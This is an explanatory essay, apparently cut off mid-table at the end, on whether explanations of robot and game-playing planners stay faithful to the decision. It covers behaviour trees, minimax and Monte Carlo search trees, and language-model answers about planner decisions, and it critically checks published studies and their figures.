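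When the person doesn't name a foil, the software works out the answer for every valid foil and merges the answers. A valid foil is an action that could have come first if the agent had taken another option at the same choice.

To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are, the study generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes and at most five children per goal, and compared the full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil. The median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant once the full answer had more than about ten parts. This is good evidence that contrastive answers stay short in large trees, but it can't show whether they keep the parts a person needs, because the conditions in a random tree don't mean anything.

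### What people made of the shorter answers

The study also recruited people online and kept 104 of 161 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each person read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about search-and-rescue drones. One group saw full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions for all six scenarios.

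People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant difference in the last two. The group given contrastive explanations trusted the systems more. Its median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drones, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 in the group given full explanations. Contrastive explanations made people feel that they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios (*p* = 0.04). This result is weak, because six independent tests would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time by chance (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

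Neither kind of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. The study suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because people trusted the system more after reading one version than the other, even though both came from the same tree and described the same decision.

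A true explanation can fail to answer the reader's question, as in one of the scenarios where people preferred the full version. A robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it, so the software left out the fact that the first side was ready. The explanation doesn't tell a reader why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. The study suggests that readers had a different foil in mind and recommends letting people state theirs.

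In the other such scenario, which looks similar, a drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation, that it wasn't at the station yet, explains why it didn't start charging on the spot. Most people would probably ask why it had stopped helping the rescuer. The reason is the low battery, which appears only in the full explanation.

### How a behaviour tree runs

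A behaviour tree regularly sends a signal, the tick, from its root to the nodes below. Each node that receives the tick runs and returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its children from left to right and stops at the first one that doesn't succeed. A fallback node also runs its children from left to right, but stops at the first one that doesn't fail.

The delivery robot's tree could have a fallback node at the root with two children. The left child is a sequence that checks for fewer than four people to the north and then goes north. The right child is the action "go south". At 12:15 the camera model predicts eight people, so the check fails, which makes the sequence fail, and the fallback node moves on to "go south". The next tick starts from the root, so the robot can switch branches if the prediction changes.

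### Explaining a behaviour tree by changing it

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) turns a tree of this kind into a causal model. Each node has one variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned. Action nodes have a third for which action was selected. The links between the variables follow the tree's rules. For example, "go north" runs only if the check before it succeeded.

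The designer then specifies which facts each node reads and writes, and how these facts affect one another. The model can have several copies of a fact, one for each stage of the tick, so a node can read a fact and then change it without creating a loop in the model.

To answer "why south and not north?", the method changes one variable at a time, recomputes everything that depends on it, and keeps the changes that lead to the foil. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then larger combinations. Changing the prediction from eight people to three makes the check succeed, and the robot goes north. One explanation is that the model predicted eight people, and with fewer than four the robot would have gone north. Another is that the check failed, which describes the same chain of causes one step closer to the action.

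The method can also explain why a node did or didn't run, why it failed, or why a fact had a certain value. It uses a log of past states, so a person can ask follow-up questions that go back through earlier ticks. In the main example, a robot runs memory exercises in which a person repeats a sequence of symbols. Someone asks why it ended the session instead of showing the sequence again. The answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or below the robot would have repeated the sequence.

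Love and colleagues tested the method by changing a single fact, running the tree again and asking about the first difference in behaviour. The method succeeded if the changed fact appeared among its explanations. They made 1,800 comparisons on 450 randomly generated combinations of tree and environment. The behaviour differed in 706 of them, and the method found the changed fact every time. In the memory exercise, which used a tree of 33 nodes and a simulated user, it also succeeded in all 196 comparisons where the behaviour differed.

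A perfect score is expected here if the code and the causal model are right, because a single change caused each difference and the method tries each change on its own. The test is therefore a useful check on the code. It provides little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, because the model of the user in the memory exercise matched the rules of the simulation. That exercise also produced 8.5 explanations per question on average and as many as 38, and the changed fact could be anywhere among them.

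### Where faithfulness by construction runs out

The explanation is faithful by construction to the control logic. If the log shows that the check failed and the fallback node moved on to "go south", then the program reached the action by those steps. Nobody has to infer them from the robot's behaviour, as the engineer did with the clock tree.

The tree's explanation stops at its leaves, though, and a leaf can contain a neural network. The robot's check depends on a camera model, and the tree doesn't show why that model predicted eight people, who could have been real nurses or figures in the life-size photograph. Love and colleagues' method can run a leaf again with different inputs, but a camera image has too many pixels to make searching through combinations of changes practical. The method also assumes that a leaf always gives the same result for the same input, which they call their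 biggest limitation. A network that samples its output at random would violate this assumption.

The frustration level in the memory exercise raises the same issue. The simulation supplied that number, but a real robot would have to estimate it, perhaps from a person's face or voice. An explanation that cited a frustration level of 0.8 would describe the program correctly even if the person was calm.

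Actions can be learned too. If "go north" runs a network that steers the robot, and the robot swerves halfway down the corridor, the tree shows only that "go north" was running. A designer could even put an entire reactive network into one leaf called "deliver the medicine", and the tree would be perfectly faithful but explain almost nothing. A leaf could also contain a planner that uses learned values at the leaves of its own search tree.

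The displayed tree may also differ from the program that runs. A goal-plan tree is an abstraction of a BDI agent, whose software stores separate plans and starts them in response to events, so someone has to make sure that the tree and the plans match. The technician's forgotten lunchtime rule could be outside either kind of tree and override it. The designer can also describe the tree incorrectly. If a choice is wrongly declared to be *xone*, two options can be available at once, and the explanation won't mention that the agent chose between them. Love and colleagues point out that if the designer forgets to list a fact that a node writes, their search can miss that node as a cause of later events.

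Errors can also enter between the tree and the reader. In the 2026 human study, software selected the parts of each explanation and a person put them into English. Two of the drone scenarios concern a request to deliver supplies, but their full explanations include "I have a task to guide the first responder". The wrong task could have come from a label in the tree or from the rewording. Participants couldn't tell which, since they saw only the sentences.

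## Is a planner's own search tree a faithful explanation?

A planner produces its search tree while it decides, so nobody has to fit the tree afterwards or write it in advance. How much the tree explains depends on the search method. In minimax search, the complete tree is the whole calculation, while the finished tree in Monte Carlo tree search holds only the final totals and leaves out the order of the steps, which affected the result.

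### Minimax search

Minimax is a method for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The planner works as follows:

1. List its own actions and the opponent's replies to each, and predict the state that follows each pair.
2. Repeat this from every predicted state, down to a fixed depth.
3. Estimate a leaf value for each state at that depth, such as the probability of winning.
4. Pass the values back up. An action is worth the lowest value among the opponent's replies to it, and a state is worth the highest value among the planner's actions there.
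5. Play the action at the root with the highest value.

In an invented game, an agent can attack, defend or save its money, and the opponent can answer in the top lane or the bottom lane. The agent looks one step ahead, and the leaf values are its probabilities of winning:

| Agent's action | Opponent answers in top lane | Opponent answers in bottom lane | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
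| Defend | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Save | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The agent defends. Attacking could lead to the best future in the table, but a sensible opponent would answer in the bottom lane. A reply that spoils an action in this way is called a refutation.

### What a real tree contains

Tug of War, a strategy game built by Lam and colleagues, has two lanes with a base at each end. Before each 30-second wave, both players can pick a lane and buy buildings that produce troops there. A game lasts up to 40 waves. The agent receives a human-readable summary of the state: the wave number, the health of the bases, its own unspent money, each side's buildings, and the number of troops of each type in each quarter of each lane.

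Three learned components build the tree. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and both players' actions. An action ranker scores the available actions so the search can keep the most promising ones. A value function estimates the probability of winning from each leaf.

The ranker chooses which 20 actions and 10 replies the search considers at the first step, and which 5 actions and 3 replies it considers at the second. The tree has 200 predicted states after the first step and 3,000 leaves after the second, so it contains 3,200 predicted transitions.

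### When the tree certifies the choice

Lam and colleagues call this tree a "sound certificate" of the decision. Anyone with the leaf values can redo the arithmetic and get the same action. This explains what the agent did only if the record includes every state and value used in the calculation and the reader knows the decision rule, including how it breaks ties. The rest of the program also must not override the result later, as the technician's forgotten lunchtime rule did in the hospital.

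Even then, the certificate proves only that the rule returns this action given these predictions and leaf values. The predictions can still be wrong, as several in this agent's trees were.

The certificate can also be much smaller than the tree. Let *v* be the value of the chosen action. Proving that this action is worth at least *v* requires all 10 replies to it, one good follow-up to each reply, and all 3 answers to each of those follow-ups, or 10 × 1 × 3 = 30 leaves. Proving that another action is worth no more than *v* requires one refuting reply, all 5 of the agent's follow-ups, and one good answer to each, or 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 leaves. The 19 other actions therefore need 95 leaves, which brings the total to 125.

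In total, 125 of the 3,000 leaves are enough to prove that none of the 20 actions beats the chosen one. In the invented game, four of the six leaves are enough: both leaves for defending, the 0.40 for attacking and the 0.54 for saving. Game programs use the same logic to skip branches that can't affect the result, which saves time.

### What even the complete tree leaves out

The search in Tug of War covers one minute of a game that can last 20 minutes. A small neural network estimates the value of each leaf, which has to account for whatever might happen after that minute. The network divides its estimate among the ways the game can end, so a reader can see that it predicts a win by, say, destroying the opponent's top base, but the tree doesn't show the reasons for that prediction.

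The tree also explains little about why the agent didn't choose an action that the ranker discarded. A player may have tens of thousands of possible actions. If there are 20,000, the ranker rejects 99.9% of them before the agent looks ahead. For those actions, the only true answer to "why not this one?" is that the ranker gave it a low score. The same limitation applies to the opponent's replies, since the real refutation of an action might be the eleventh reply on a list that stops at ten.

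The ranker and the value function aren't independent, because both come from one learned function, *Q*(*s*, *a*). The ranker uses *Q* directly, and the value function takes the highest *Q* among the actions in a state. A single error in *Q* could therefore both hide a good action and make a bad future look good.

The reason for a move can be missing from the search tree, as in a chess example from *Explainable Search* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020). A student asks why the program suggests a timid move when a bold one would capture the enemy queen. The capture leads to an obviously bad exchange, and the program's chess knowledge steered the search away from it, so the tree hardly contains it. The paper suggests running another search that favours such captures and comparing the results. The methods in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier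 and colleagues, 2024) and *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) also extend the tree when a question falls outside it.

The new branch can show the student why the capture is bad, but it played no part in the original choice. The program left the capture out because of its learned guidance. A faithful answer would distinguish this reason from what the later search found.

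A third gap is that people may not be able to read the states in the tree. They can read the Tug of War tree because its designers chose a readable description of the game. Lam and colleagues warn that a tree is harder to read when the planner searches over learned internal states that have no set meaning. The best-known case is MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. It turns its observations into a list of numbers, and a learned model predicts the next list from the current one and an action. Training makes the lists useful for predicting rewards, values and good moves, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to reconstruct the board from them.

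MuZero's tree still has readable actions on its branches, and anyone can check its counts and values against the final choice. But its states are lists of numbers. If the hospital robot worked this way, its search tree would have (0.31, −1.20, …) in place of "eight people to the north", and nobody reading it could notice that the eight people were only in a photograph. An engineer could train another network to draw pictures from the lists, but those pictures would be a further explanation that someone would have to test for faithfulness.

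### Monte Carlo tree search

In many problems the planner can't examine every combination of actions even a few steps ahead. Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, grows its tree one node at a time and spends most of its effort where the results look promising. Bustin and Goldman (2024), in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, describe four steps, which the planner repeats until it runs out of time:

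1. Selection: start at the root and pick an action at each node until the path reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: add a new node there, unless the game has ended.
3. Evaluation: estimate the new node's value, either by simulating play to the end or with a neural network. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, uses a network.
4. Passing back: add one visit to every node on the path, and update each node's average value.

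Selection commonly uses a formula called UCT, short for "upper confidence bound applied to trees". At each node, the planner picks the action *a* with the highest score:

score(*a*) = mean value of *a* + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*(*a*)).

*N* is the number of visits to the node, *n*(*a*) is the number of those visits that took action *a*, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the planner explores. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried from that node.

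The values passed back up the tree are averages. If a node has 9 visits and a mean of 0.60, and the next evaluation is 0.80, its mean becomes 0.62. In minimax, a single refutation changes an action's value immediately, but an average changes slowly. If an action has 600 visits and a mean of 0.61 when the search finds a strong refutation, and the next 50 evaluations average 0.20, the mean falls only to 0.58. The number displayed beside an action is therefore not the value of the best line below it.

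When time runs out, the planner usually plays the root action with the most visits. The visit counts at the root are a trivial certificate for this choice. Explaining how the counts arose is harder, because each visit depended on the mean values at that moment, and the finished tree contains only the final ones. Bustin and Goldman reasonably regard the tree's structure as a summary of the choices that built it, but the summary omits the order of those choices.

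Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, point out that two runs of the same search on the same problem can build different trees and choose different actions. Reconstructing a single decision requires a log of every iteration or an exact rerun with the same random numbers. A chronological log can also preserve information that the final tree loses. *Exploring Explainable Multi-player MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* (2025) uses process mining, a family of methods for reconstructing procedures from event logs, to study programs that combine MCTS with minimax.

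### The most visited action may not have the highest value

Suppose an MCTS agent has two actions at the root. A has 600 visits and a mean value of 0.61, and B has 40 visits and a mean value of 0.64. The agent plays A because it plays the most visited action. It would be false to explain that the agent chose A because A had the highest value. This mistake is easy to make because the search visits good actions more often, so the most visited action usually also has the highest mean value.

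The agent's rule is reasonable. If each evaluation is a win or a loss, the mean of 40 evaluations has a standard error of about 0.08, so B's lead of 0.03 could easily be chance. But the explanation is still false, because the rule doesn't compare means.

"A had the most visits" is true, but it doesn't explain why. The agent may have played A because the search stopped when it did. Suppose *c* = 0.5 and B's first 20 evaluations averaged 0.38, so the search mostly ignored B. Then it found a strong continuation after B, and the next 20 evaluations averaged 0.90, raising B's mean to 0.64 just as time ran out. At that point the UCT scores are about 0.66 for A and 0.84 for B, so the next visit would go to B. If B's mean stayed at 0.64, B would receive the next 561 visits and become the most visited action.

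The same totals could also arise from a prior, the probability that the network gives an action before any look-ahead. AlphaZero uses a variant of the formula in which the bonus also grows with this prior. If A's prior were much higher than B's, A could collect 600 visits to B's 40 even if B averaged 0.64 throughout. A reader with only the final totals can't tell whether B had bad luck or a low prior.

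Baier and Kaisers describe a known weakness of selective search, which can neglect an action for a long time because another action happened to get better results in its first few samples. Their program lets a user request more search on the neglected action and see whether the recommendation changes.

The mismatch between visits and values also occurs in real games. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, generated explanations for an MCTS agent that can play over 1,400 games. In one Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe position, the agent's move had 4,922 visits and an estimated 54.04% chance of winning. Another move had fewer visits but an estimated chance 0.02% higher. The explanation correctly gave the visit count as the reason for the agent's choice.

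### How shortening a tree misleads

A search tree can have thousands of nodes, so a usable explanation has to leave most of them out. Baier and Kaisers divide this task into choosing which nodes to show and summarising what lies below them. Either step can change the apparent reason for a decision.

A common choice is to show the best line, which consists of the chosen action, the opponent's best reply, the best follow-up and so on. The Tug of War interface starts with this line and lets people open the alternatives. A separate graph compares the estimated chances of winning for all 20 root actions. In the invented game, the best line is "defend, bottom lane, 0.55". It omits the refutation that ruled out attacking. It also omits the score for saving, 0.54, which was close enough that a small change to one leaf would have reversed the decision.

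Baier and Kaisers' explainer for the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough shows the best line together with the main alternatives at each step, so users can see close rivals. It also compares the recommended move with all the other moves pooled together, which can hide a close rival. Suppose the recommended move wins 61% of its simulations, one alternative wins 60%, and the other nine each win 30%. If all ten alternatives have equally many simulations, their pooled win rate is 33%, and the recommended move appears far ahead. Users can avoid this by asking the explainer about a specific alternative.

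Bustin and Goldman shorten trees by removing whole subtrees while trying to lose as little information as possible. They work on a driving planner with seven actions, such as braking harshly or moving left. Their measure is entropy, which treats each action's share of the visits, *p*(*a*), as a probability:

*H*(tree) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*) + Σ *p*(*a*) × *H*(subtree below *a*).

Entropy is low when the search concentrated on a few branches and high when it spread out evenly. Bustin and Goldman suggest using it to generate statements about how confident the planner is in its future choices. But entropy can also be low because early luck or the network's prior steered the search toward one branch. In the example with 600 and 40 visits, the entropy at the root is only 0.34 bits out of a possible 1, which looks like confidence in A, although B has the higher mean.

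The same weighting affects what gets cut. The structure below B has a weight of only 40/640, or about 6%, so removing it could lose little information by this measure, even though B is the rival that a reader most needs to see.

### A check for shortened trees

A shortened tree should at least reproduce the decision. Someone who has the full tree can delete everything that the display leaves out, run the agent's decision rule on the rest, and compare the results. The rule should return the same action with the same margin, meaning the lead of the chosen action over the runner-up. Here is the check for several displays of the invented game:

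| What the display includes | Action the rule returns | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | Defend | 0.01 over saving |
| Defend, bottom lane (0.55) | Defend | None, as there is no rival |
| The same, plus attack, top lane (0.90) | Attack | 0.35 over defending |
| The same, but with attack, bottom lane (0.40) instead | Defend | 0.15 over attacking |
| The last display, plus save, top lane (0.54) | Defend | 0.01 over saving |

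Showing only the best line gives the right action, but only because there are no alternatives to compare, so a missing margin should count as a failure. Adding the most attractive future for attacking makes the display favour attacking, which is the wrong action, even though every number shown is accurate. Adding the refutation restores the right action but makes a close decision look clear. Only the last display gives both the right action and the right margin.

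A display can pass the check without being a certificate. The last display omits the opponent's top-lane response to defending. If that leaf had been worth 0.30 instead of 0.70, the agent would have saved its money, but the display would have looked the same. Adding the missing leaf produces the four-leaf certificate, which a reader can check without the full tree.

If an MCTS agent plays the most visited action, the margin between actions has to be measured in visits. A leads B by 560 visits (600 to 40), but B has the higher mean value. A reader who sees only the mean values and picks the highest will choose B, so the values alone can't explain the agent's choice. Showing the visit counts as well lets the reader see that the agent chose A for its visits.

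The check is less informative about the lower branches of an MCTS tree. Deleting them doesn't change the stored counts at the root, so any display with all the root counts will pass, even if the futures it shows had little effect on A's 600 visits.

### Explaining the search through its enhancements

In 2024, An and colleagues wrote that there was no well-established way to explain the decisions of MCTS. Visit counts and means are available in any game, but a reader can learn little from them. Kowalski and colleagues propose using enhancements, which are extra statistics that programmers add to strengthen the search. These statistics need no expert knowledge of the game, so they can help explain decisions in games that nobody has studied.

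One enhancement keeps the average result of each move across all simulations, regardless of position. Another keeps the average result of each pair of consecutive moves, which shows how well a move does as a reply. In one Breakthrough position, three other moves had clearly better overall averages than the move the agent played, but the agent's move had by far the best average as a reply to the opponent's last move. The explanation can therefore show that a usually mediocre move is strong in this position.

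Another enhancement carries proven results up the tree. For each branch, it stores the best and worst outcomes that are still possible. If both are wins, the move is a proven win. In another Breakthrough position, the agent's move led to a proven win in two turns. Such a proof doesn't depend on lucky samples, and if the program has the rules right, it shows that the move is good, which visit counts and averages can't do.

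A position from Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row, shows why a faithful explanation has to mention any enhancement that steered the search. The agent chose a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, up to 100%. The choice would look absurd if the explanation gave only these estimates. But the search also used an enhancement called GRAVE, which gives each move an extra score based on simulations in which it was played later. The explanation attributed the agent's choice to these extra scores, which were slightly worse for the 95 other moves.

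The same explanation described the position as balanced but 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins. The search had made 4,671 passes and spent 1,111 of them on the move it played, so the other moves averaged about 16 each. Many of those apparent wins probably came from a few lucky simulations. The explanation reported the stored numbers accurately but was misleading about the position.

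Kowalski and colleagues acknowledge that enhancements often alter the search drastically. If someone switches one on just to collect material for explanations, those explanations describe the enhanced agent, which may play differently from the original. Even when an enhancement was already active, it may not have decided the move. The GRAVE scores are a plausible reason for the Gomoku choice, but confirming this would take at least a rerun without them. Kowalski and colleagues present example positions as a proof of concept and don't report such a test.

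People may not want the search's own statistics in any case. In a study also called *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) asked 22 people, mostly AI experts, to rate explanations of MCTS moves in SameGame, a puzzle about clearing groups of coloured blocks. Explanations based on search statistics, such as the highest score found, averaged 2.47 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.79 for explanations based on the board, such as the size of the groups after the move.

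The popular explanations are less closely connected to the decision. The simulations favoured large groups of one colour, so group size did affect the search. But other features in the explanations, such as the average height of the columns, may only describe the board that the move led to. Sironi and colleagues also included a deceptive explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for a rejected one. It still averaged 3.45 for usefulness, close to the score for the board-based explanations.

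## Does a verbal account of a search tree stay true to it?

Few people want to read a search tree, even a shortened one. A bus dispatcher who wonders why a passenger didn't get the nearest vehicle would rather type the question and read a short answer. Researchers have built software that answers such questions about MCTS decisions, but its answers can be false even when the recorded tree is complete and correct.

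### Between the tree and the sentence

The software takes four steps, and each can introduce a different error. Suppose the hospital engineer asks "why not north?" about the robot's 12:15 trip, for which the planner computed values of −140 for north and −100 for south.

1. Interpret the question. The software has to work out which decision and which action she means. It might take her question to be about the north corridor in general.
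2. Find the nodes. It might open the tree from 15:00, when north was the better choice.
3. Compute the evidence. It might subtract the two values in the wrong order and conclude that north was ahead by 40.
4. Word the answer. It might write −104 for −140, leave out a corridor, or blame something the planner never considered, such as the time of day.

The engineer sees only the final sentence. To find out where an error came from, she needs the output of every step.

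### Translating a question into logic

The 2024 explainer by An and colleagues is for dispatchers of a transport service in which passengers book rides and share vehicles. MCTS assigns each new request to a vehicle, taking into account further requests that may follow. The dispatcher picks a ready-made question and fills in the blanks, such as which passenger and whether the question is about pickup or drop-off. The software then turns the question into a formula. For "will the passenger be picked up on time?", the formula is

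AG(t_est ≤ t_p + t_a).

Here t_p is the requested pickup time, t_a is the allowed delay, and t_est is the planner's estimate. The paper calls t_est a travel time, but the comparison only makes sense if it is an arrival time. The letters A and G come from computation tree logic, a notation for statements about branching futures. A means "on every branch" and G means "at every point along it". The formula therefore means that, on every branch, the expected pickup is never later than the requested time plus the allowed delay. Two other letters, E and F, mean "on at least one branch" and "at some point".

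In an invented example, a passenger asks for a pickup at 10:00 and the allowance is 15 minutes, so the limit is 10:15. The planner considers sending vehicle 3 and predicts two more requests. Each could be elsewhere in the city or on the vehicle's route, where it would add a stop. The tree has six predicted states:

| First request | Second request | Expected pickup | By 10:15? |
|---|---|---|---|
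| Elsewhere | Not yet made | 10:08 | Yes |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | 10:08 | Yes |
| Elsewhere | On the route | 10:13 | Yes |
| On the route | Not yet made | 10:13 | Yes |
| On the route | Elsewhere | 10:13 | Yes |
| On the route | On the route | 10:21 | No |

The software checks the states one by one. The last one breaks the limit, so the formula is false. If the search had not examined that future, the formula would have been true, because "every branch" only covers branches in the tree.

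The translation into logic can itself go wrong. The paper gives two translations of the question of whether a passenger will be dropped off too late. The formula in the introduction means that the passenger is late in every future, and the one in a later section means that the passenger is on time in every future. Both are false for pickups in the small tree. Software using the first formula would report that the passenger won't be late, while software using the second would warn of a possible delay. The warning is right, since EF(t_est > t_p + t_a), "late at some point on at least one branch", is true here.

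### Percentages and reasons

A dispatcher also needs to know how likely a delay is. The explainer therefore reports the average delay, its range and a percentage, which it computes from the violations across all the nodes that the search added. In the small tree, one state in six is late, or 17%. But if the first request has a 20% chance of being on the route and the second then has a 50% chance, the probability of a late pickup is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The share of late nodes also depends on which branches the search explored most. It would therefore be wrong to present the 17% of predicted states that are late as a 17% chance of a late pickup. One of the paper's sample answers does describe such a percentage as a chance of delay.

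The last step fills in another template. For a late drop-off, the template gives the vehicle's other stops as the "primary reason", and the software supplies only the number of stops. If slow traffic caused the delay, the dispatcher would still read that the other stops caused it. Recomputing the delay without those stops would show whether they caused it.

A formula can also describe a plan correctly without having influenced the planner. One of the explainer's formulas tests whether a route has a reasonable number of stops. The planner's reward consists of the share of requests served, the punctuality of pickups and of drop-offs, so extra stops affect the reward only through these measures. The explanation "That vehicle would make too many stops" could therefore be true even if the planner rejected the vehicle for another reason.

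### What the 82 participants rated

An and colleagues asked 82 people to compare the written answers with a map of the vehicles and with a picture of the search tree. About 40% of them knew nothing about MCTS. In each of five scenarios, all participants rated how well they understood each explanation, how satisfying and how complete it seemed, and whether it helped them judge the planner's reliability. The written answers got the highest average rating on all four questions in every scenario.

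This is decent evidence that dispatchers would prefer sentences to a picture of a tree. It isn't evidence that the sentences are faithful to the tree, because the study didn't ask people to check answers against it or include false answers to see whether ratings would drop. In the SameGame study, people rated a deliberately deceptive explanation almost as useful as the honest ones.

One result suggests that people read too much into the answers. On average, they rated the statement that the explanation "says how accurate the planning algorithm is" about 4 out of 5. But the delays and scores in the published sample answers come from the planner's own simulations, which nobody had compared with real journeys.

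### Adding a language model

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets people ask questions in their own words, because ready-made questions are restrictive. A language model sorts each question about a decision into one of 26 types and writes the matching logical statement. Ordinary code then finds the nodes and computes the evidence, which may come from a single node, an average over many nodes, or a comparison of two branches. A language model turns this evidence into an answer. For questions about the service or MCTS in general, the system uses a knowledge base of about 3,000 words instead.

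This division of labour keeps the language model away from the arithmetic, but it can still misread the question or misreport the result. To test the system, An and colleagues wrote 620 questions, each with a reference answer, and ran each question three times. They scored the answers with two automatic measures, FactCC and BERTScore:

| System | FactCC, one attempt | FactCC, three attempts | BERTScore, one attempt | BERTScore, three attempts |
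|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 25.8% | 34.6% | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 with logic | 67.9% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 42.3% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT with logic | 72.1% | 81.4% | 88.5% | 94.8% |

The gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them comes from the logic. The paper doesn't state how much of the search tree the plain models received, and a model without the right evidence would do badly however well it reasoned. The last two rows may also use different models, since the text names GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o as the system's model.

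The paper also doesn't explain how it calculated the percentages. They look like pass rates, since all sixteen published figures match whole numbers of passes out of 520. To two decimal places, the first FactCC score is 25.77%, or 134 passes, and the first BERTScore figure is 6.15%, or 32 passes. The figures don't fit a total of 620, so about 100 questions seem to be missing from the table. The figures for three attempts probably count a question as passed if any of its three answers passed, but a dispatcher who asks once wouldn't benefit from the extra attempts.

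*LogiEx* (2026), a later version of the system, claims up to 7.9 times higher semantic similarity and 1.6 times higher factual consistency than plain language models. Both numbers match ratios in the 2025 table at three attempts (97.5 to 12.3 for Llama's BERTScore, and 81.4 to 51.2 for GPT's FactCC). If they come from that table, the first number means that 7.9 times as many answers passed a similarity test, not that the answers were 7.9 times as similar.

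### What FactCC and BERTScore compare

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built FactCC, a classifier that checks summaries of news articles. It reads a source document and one sentence, then labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent with the document. They trained it on about a million examples made from news stories. To make the inconsistent examples, a program swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed a "not". A summarization system's score is usually the share of its output that FactCC labels consistent, as in *Noisy Self-Knowledge Distillation for Text Summarization* (2020).

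FactCC's average accuracy across the two labels was 74% on 503 sentences that people had labelled, where guessing would give 50%. If it were equally accurate on both labels, a system that never made an error would score 74% and one that was always wrong would score 26%. The one-attempt scores in the table cover almost exactly that range. FactCC may be more or less accurate on text about bus dispatch, so the gap between 72.1% and 100% is weak evidence of how many answers were false.

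BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) measures how similar an answer is to a reference text. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers that depends on its context. The precision, *P*, is the average similarity between each token in the answer and its closest match in the reference. The recall, *R*, is the same average with the answer and reference swapped, and the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) sets a threshold on this score to decide whether an answer passes.

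The method recognises paraphrases well but handles numbers poorly. *FinNuE* (2025) compares three financial sentences that are identical except for one figure. Two sentences whose figures differ by 0.44 percentage points score 0.964, while two whose figures differ by 36 points score 0.976. An answer with a badly wrong risk estimate could therefore pass easily.

Both measures compare one text with another, and neither reruns the planner. Suppose the reference answer states that vehicle 3 won because it had fewer stops. An answer that repeats this would score well on both measures, even if the number of stops had no effect on the choice. Kryściński and colleagues say that FactCC checks a sentence against its source and doesn't guarantee that the source is true. This limitation matters in practice. When Love and colleagues had language models explain the decisions of behaviour trees, the models,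 especially the smaller one, consistently named reasons that failed a causal test, because changing the named fact didn't produce the behaviour the person had asked about.

### Doing without the logic

Experts must create new question types, variables and formulas for every new task. Lu and colleagues do without these in a system from May 2026. A language model, Llama 3.3, identifies the type of question and the state, action or path it concerns. A rule-based check with a person involved then determines whether the tree holds enough evidence, and if it doesn't, the planner searches further. The model then receives the matching statistics from the tree and writes the answer.

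They tested the system with 21 questions they wrote themselves about FrozenLake, the slippery-ice task that Vos and Verwer also used. The language model identified the right state for 20 questions and the right type of question for 18, but the right action for only 15. This is a serious weakness for "why this and not that?" questions, because mistaking the action means explaining the wrong decision. The evidence check was right all 21 times, though the credit belongs to the rules and the person rather than the language model.

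Lu and colleagues then checked whether each answer mentioned the agent's action, the risks and the action in the question. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check that applied. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is wide, from roughly 50% to 86%. Some counts also differ between the paper's text and its table. The number of answers that mentioned the agent's action is 15 in the text and 16 in the table. For the action in the question, the count is 16 out of 18 in the text and 19 out of 19 in the table.

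These are checks for keywords, so an answer can pass with the wrong numbers. Lu and colleagues present them as an initial test, not a full assessment.

### Checking one answer line by line

The paper prints one answer in full, to the question of why the agent chose to go left at state 6. According to the answer, left had the highest average value of any action (−0.733), and the agent rejected down and right because of their high risks (34.1% and 60.0%, respectively) and lower values. In the supporting data listed after the answer, however, the risk of going down is 78.4%, not 34.1%.

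The two figures for the risk of going down, 34.1% and 78.4%, can't both be right. The list gives left a risk of 58.4%. If the risk of going down were 34.1%, it would be the safest of the three actions, and the agent couldn't have rejected it for being riskier than left. If the risk is 78.4%, the explanation's comparison with left holds.

The answer also never mentions going up, although an agent in FrozenLake can move in four directions. Lu and colleagues point out this omission but not the conflicting figures. Readers can't tell whether up was unavailable, barely explored or left out by mistake. They also can't confirm that left had the highest value, because the value for up is missing.

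Two simple checks would catch these faults. A number check takes each figure in the answer, identifies the state, action and statistic it refers to, and compares it with the entry in the recorded tree. A coverage check lists the actions available in the state and removes those that the answer discusses. Anything left over needs a mention or a reason for its absence. Applied to the sample answer, they give:

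| Claim in the answer | What to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
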